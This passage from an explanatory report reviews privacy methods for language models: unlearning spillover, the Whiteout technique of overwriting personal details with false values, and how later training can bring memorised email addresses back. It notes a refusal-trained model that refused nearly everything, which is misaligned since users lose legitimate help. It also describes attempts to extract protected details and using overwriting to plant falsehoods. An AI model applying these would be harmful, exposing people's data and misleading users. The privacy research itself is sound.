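Unlearning one person's data can also affect people who never asked to be forgotten. In a test by Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent hid details left out of the unlearning data as thoroughly as those included, and fine-tuning recovered about 54 per cent of both. The effect was strongest for details that had pulled the parameters in similar directions during training, with a correlation of 0.73, and did not follow the network of who had emailed whom. All the details shared one question format, which may have made them easier to forget together.

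This spread helps privacy when the neighbouring facts are other people's secrets, but does harm when users need those facts. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that the damage weakens as text becomes less related in meaning to the forgotten material, but still reaches other subjects. If a company made its chatbot forget Oskarby's fine, the chatbot might get worse at describing drink-driving law, and slightly worse at topics with no obvious connection. Su could partly predict the damage by comparing the text to forget with the text used for testing, so a company could identify risky requests before changing the model.

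Another way to limit the damage is to make the model forget the most dangerous details most thoroughly. *UnPII* (2026) ranks details by the risk of exposing them alone or together, since a birth date is more useful to a thief alongside a home address. On 1,700 artificial details, the method improved a combined score for forgetting, preserving general ability and handling new questions by up to 5 per cent over three existing methods. It needed 27.5 per cent more fine-tuning time on average. The gain is modest, but the approach suits life events, which often do the most harm when exposed together.

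### Replacing a fact with a false one

Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, argue that a company only needs to break a model's link between a person and a date, and doesn't need to make the model forget either one. Their method, Whiteout, trains the model to link the person with a false date instead.

To test whether the problem was real, they first asked Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, about 28 public figures, including actors, athletes, politicians and federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. The model gave a precise birthday for all of them, a consistent email address for 58 per cent and a consistent home address for 54 per cent. The email and home addresses may not be real, because a model can repeat an invented address consistently. Celebrities' birthdays are also on Wikipedia, so the test is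 weak evidence about people like Oskarby, whose birth dates GPT-4o rarely got right.

Whiteout then works in three steps:

1. Software chooses a false value. For a birthday this is a different valid date, for an email address it uses an internet domain that doesn't exist, and for a home address it invents a location and checks that no such address exists.
2. The model to be protected writes about ten varied sentences that state the false value.
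3. The company fine-tunes the model on these sentences in the ordinary way.

The model writes the sentences itself, so they resemble text it would normally produce, which should limit side effects. For models that reason before answering, the samples must also include invented reasoning.

The method relies on the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1:

probability of the true date ≤ 1 − probability of the false date

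If fine-tuning raises the probability of the false date to 99.9 per cent, the true date can have a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. Ordinary training also has a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks, because it lowers a penalty that can't fall below zero.

In one example, the method was meant to replace the true date, 8 August 1981, with a false one, 23 July 1970. Before the change, the model gave "August" a probability of 99 per cent. Afterwards it gave "August" 0.14 per cent and "July" only 12 per cent. Its most likely month was October, at 58 per cent.

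That 0.14 per cent could be a trace of the kind that Hu and colleagues exploited, since a model with no information might give about 8 per cent. However, seven of the twelve months together received only about 6 per cent, so August may not have stood out. A membership test on five people's birthdays supports this more reassuring explanation, because the true dates scored about the same as the average of 500 random wrong ones.

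### How well Whiteout protected people

Ha and colleagues tested Whiteout on six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and on GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Their data covered 21 public figures and 29 invented people. When the four smallest models didn't already answer consistently, the researchers first planted artificial details. They asked for each protected detail 100 times, using ten wordings.

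Before protection, the open models revealed the details in at least 88 per cent of their answers on average, and afterwards they revealed them in none. Indirect questions, such as asking for the birthday of "the writer of the Harry Potter books" or for the date on which someone gets a year older, did not draw out the details either. When 100 answers about a single detail contain no leak, the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but the same result across many details and models makes a rate that high unlikely in general.

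Ten sentences were enough to overwrite even a detail that the researchers had planted with 1,000 training samples, but a detail planted with 10,000 samples needed 100. Oskarby's birthday appears on a single page, so it should be easy to overwrite if the model has memorized it at all.

General ability changed little. The table for Llama 3.2 below shows each older method at two settings, one where the researchers limited the damage and one where they required full protection. In the first test, the model picks which of two solutions to an everyday physical problem makes sense. In the second, it answers easy science questions.

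| Method | Answers without the true detail | Everyday problems | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Whiteout | 100% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent, limited | 0% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent, full | 100% | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| NPO, limited | 33% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| NPO, full | 100% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Refusal, limited | 0% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusal, full | 100% | 0.02 | 0.66 |

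The model trained to refuse scored 0.02 on the everyday problems. Guessing would get half of them right, so the score suggests that the model had started refusing nearly everything. A Gemma model treated with NPO produced strings of repeated months.

The comparison favours Whiteout because the researchers ran the other methods without any text for the model to retain. Their reason is that Whiteout doesn't need such text, but a company would probably use some if it improved the result. The older methods can also do less damage than the table suggests. After gradient ascent in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model revealed almost none of the details when asked directly, and its score on the news barely changed.

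Whiteout still worked when Ha and colleagues used it to protect 500 people at once in each of three small models, and benchmark scores fell by at most a few points. Protecting one detail in GPT-4o-mini and testing the result cost about $0.14. At that price, a company could handle 47,000 requests a month, the number of web addresses that people ask Google to delist, for less than $7,000. But 47,000 is 94 times the largest number in the trial, and new requests would arrive every month.

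The check on whether the protected models kept related knowledge was small. They still correctly stated five other facts about each of five famous people, such as where the person had studied. A more demanding test would cover the birthdays of unprotected people, since forgetting also affected unrelated people's details in the Enron experiment.

### Attempts to undo the overwriting

The researchers then tried to recover the true details from three of the protected models. They told the models not to refuse, rejected one answer after another, and supplied part of the secret, such as the birth year. They also used optimised prompts and stored the parameters at lower precision, which has undone some forms of unlearning. None of these attempts recovered a protected detail. Ha and colleagues suggest that many of the attempts failed because they were designed to overcome refusals, and a model treated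 with Whiteout doesn't refuse.

Two further attempts assumed that the attacker knew much more. In one, the attacker had the true details of four out of five protected people and trained the model on them, but this did not recover the fifth person's detail. In the other, the attacker knew the false values and tried to make the model unlearn them, which produced gibberish.

These results are impressive, but the attempt to retrain the model was mild. It used details about four people, whereas Chen and colleagues recovered most of the Enron details by fine-tuning on 50 examples. Chen and colleagues also got much worse results with replacement answers, as training on random substitutes raised direct leakage from 14.5 to 30.7 per cent. Whiteout instead uses one consistent false value and sentences the model wrote itself, which may explain its success, but neither study compares the two methods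 directly.

The trial on GPT-4o-mini was narrower. OpenAI's safeguards already kept the model from giving out home addresses, so the researchers tried to overwrite the birthdays of four famous people and the addresses of two public buildings. All six changes worked. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some other requests, including one to change Hillary Clinton's birthday.

### What the false fact costs

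After Whiteout, more than 80 per cent of the models' answers matched the chosen false value exactly. A company that used Whiteout would be deliberately making its chatbot state something untrue about a real person, the kind of error Max Schrems complained about. Someone who asks for protection may accept this, but other people might rely on the answer. A nurse or bank clerk who checked Oskarby's date against a chatbot could wrongly conclude that she was lying.

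The company also has to know the true detail, to be sure that the replacement differs from it and to check that the model no longer reveals it. Ha and colleagues assume that a regulator has confirmed the person's identity and that the model discloses the detail. A random birthday would almost never match the real one, so the company could choose one without asking for the real date, but it then couldn't test whether the protection worked. A company that handled many requests would build up a verified list of what people most want to hide, which would be valuable to thieves.

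The trial covered only birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, so it doesn't show whether Whiteout can protect life events. A birthday can be replaced with thousands of other harmless dates, but a harmless substitute for Oskarby's hospital stay is much harder to find. The company could train the model to say she spent those three weeks on holiday, but this would give her a past that her family and friends know is false. Replacing her fine with a lesser offence would still leave her with a record, and replacing it with no offence would make the chatbot falsely tell an employer that her record is clean. In both cases the model might still infer the truth from other text.

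Whiteout also assumes that the true detail has already disappeared from the web and public records, so it can't stop a chatbot with web search from finding Oskarby's birthday on the choir's page.

Others could use the same technique to spread falsehoods. Ha and colleagues made two open models give a wrong address for the White House and a wrong start date for the First World War. They recommend that companies check who is asking for a change and screen fine-tuning data for attempts to alter established facts. Neither measure would stop someone from changing a model on their own computer.

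### Details that return after unrelated training

Companies continue to train their models after release, which can unintentionally make details easier to extract. *Sleeping Secrets* shows how a model's earlier training affects what later training can bring back. The researchers first trained six small models on 3,000 name and email pairs from the Enron collection. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text, after which the models recalled fewer of the addresses. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on 50 examples it had generated itself, without giving it any real addresses.

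This raised the number of correct addresses by 6 to 21 out of 100, depending on the model. The largest gain was in a version of GPT-2, from 42 to 63. To check whether the model had just become better at guessing, the researchers applied the same change to a copy that had never trained on those 100 addresses. It got 13 right both before and after. In a separate run, the generated examples involved none of the people in the original training or the test, and the first model still improved to 57.

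The effect weakened sharply when the researchers replaced email addresses with random codes unrelated to the name. A date of birth is more like such a code, so Oskarby's may be less likely to return in this way. The effect also almost disappeared after unlearning with NPO. With a strong setting, the model gave 32 of the 100 addresses both before and after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found much higher recovery after NPO, but they used different models and fine-tuned them on real examples, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

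In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah tested reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to improve reasoning. The model tries to answer questions, and software adjusts its parameters to make highly scored answers more likely. The researchers used 1,052 factual questions, mostly on obscure subjects, and gave the highest score to answers that contained the correct fact. None of the questions involved an email address.

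Before and after this training, the researchers asked each model for the Enron email addresses of 200 people, leaving out addresses that followed an obvious pattern based on the person's name. They counted an address as recalled if it appeared in any of several attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Recalled before | Recalled after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
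| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the increase was from 31 people to 74. Its refusal rate didn't change, so the training must have made the addresses easier to recall, not just made the model more likely to answer. When the researchers asked the models for a list of Enron addresses, without giving any names, the number of real ones rose from 50 to 83 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 5 to 65 for Qwen3.5. About 82 per cent of the addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, both before and after training.

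The table probably overstates the average effect somewhat, because Zhang and Mireshghallah reported the version of each model that recalled the most addresses. The largest model had the largest increase, but the three models also differ in design and training text, so size may not be the reason. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal information, yet one of their examples asks for a named person's date of birth. If practice at recalling birthdays from Wikipedia can help a model produce private email addresses, it might also help the model produce a birthday from a choir's website, but they didn't test this.

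Neither study applied this kind of reinforcement learning to a model after unlearning or overwriting, so it is unclear how well Whiteout would withstand it. Researchers could test this by overwriting a set of memorised birthdays, training the model on unrelated facts, and asking for the birthdays again. Until someone does, a company that has protected Oskarby's date of birth in one version of its chatbot would need to repeat the test after every update, and would have to keep the true date on file to do so.
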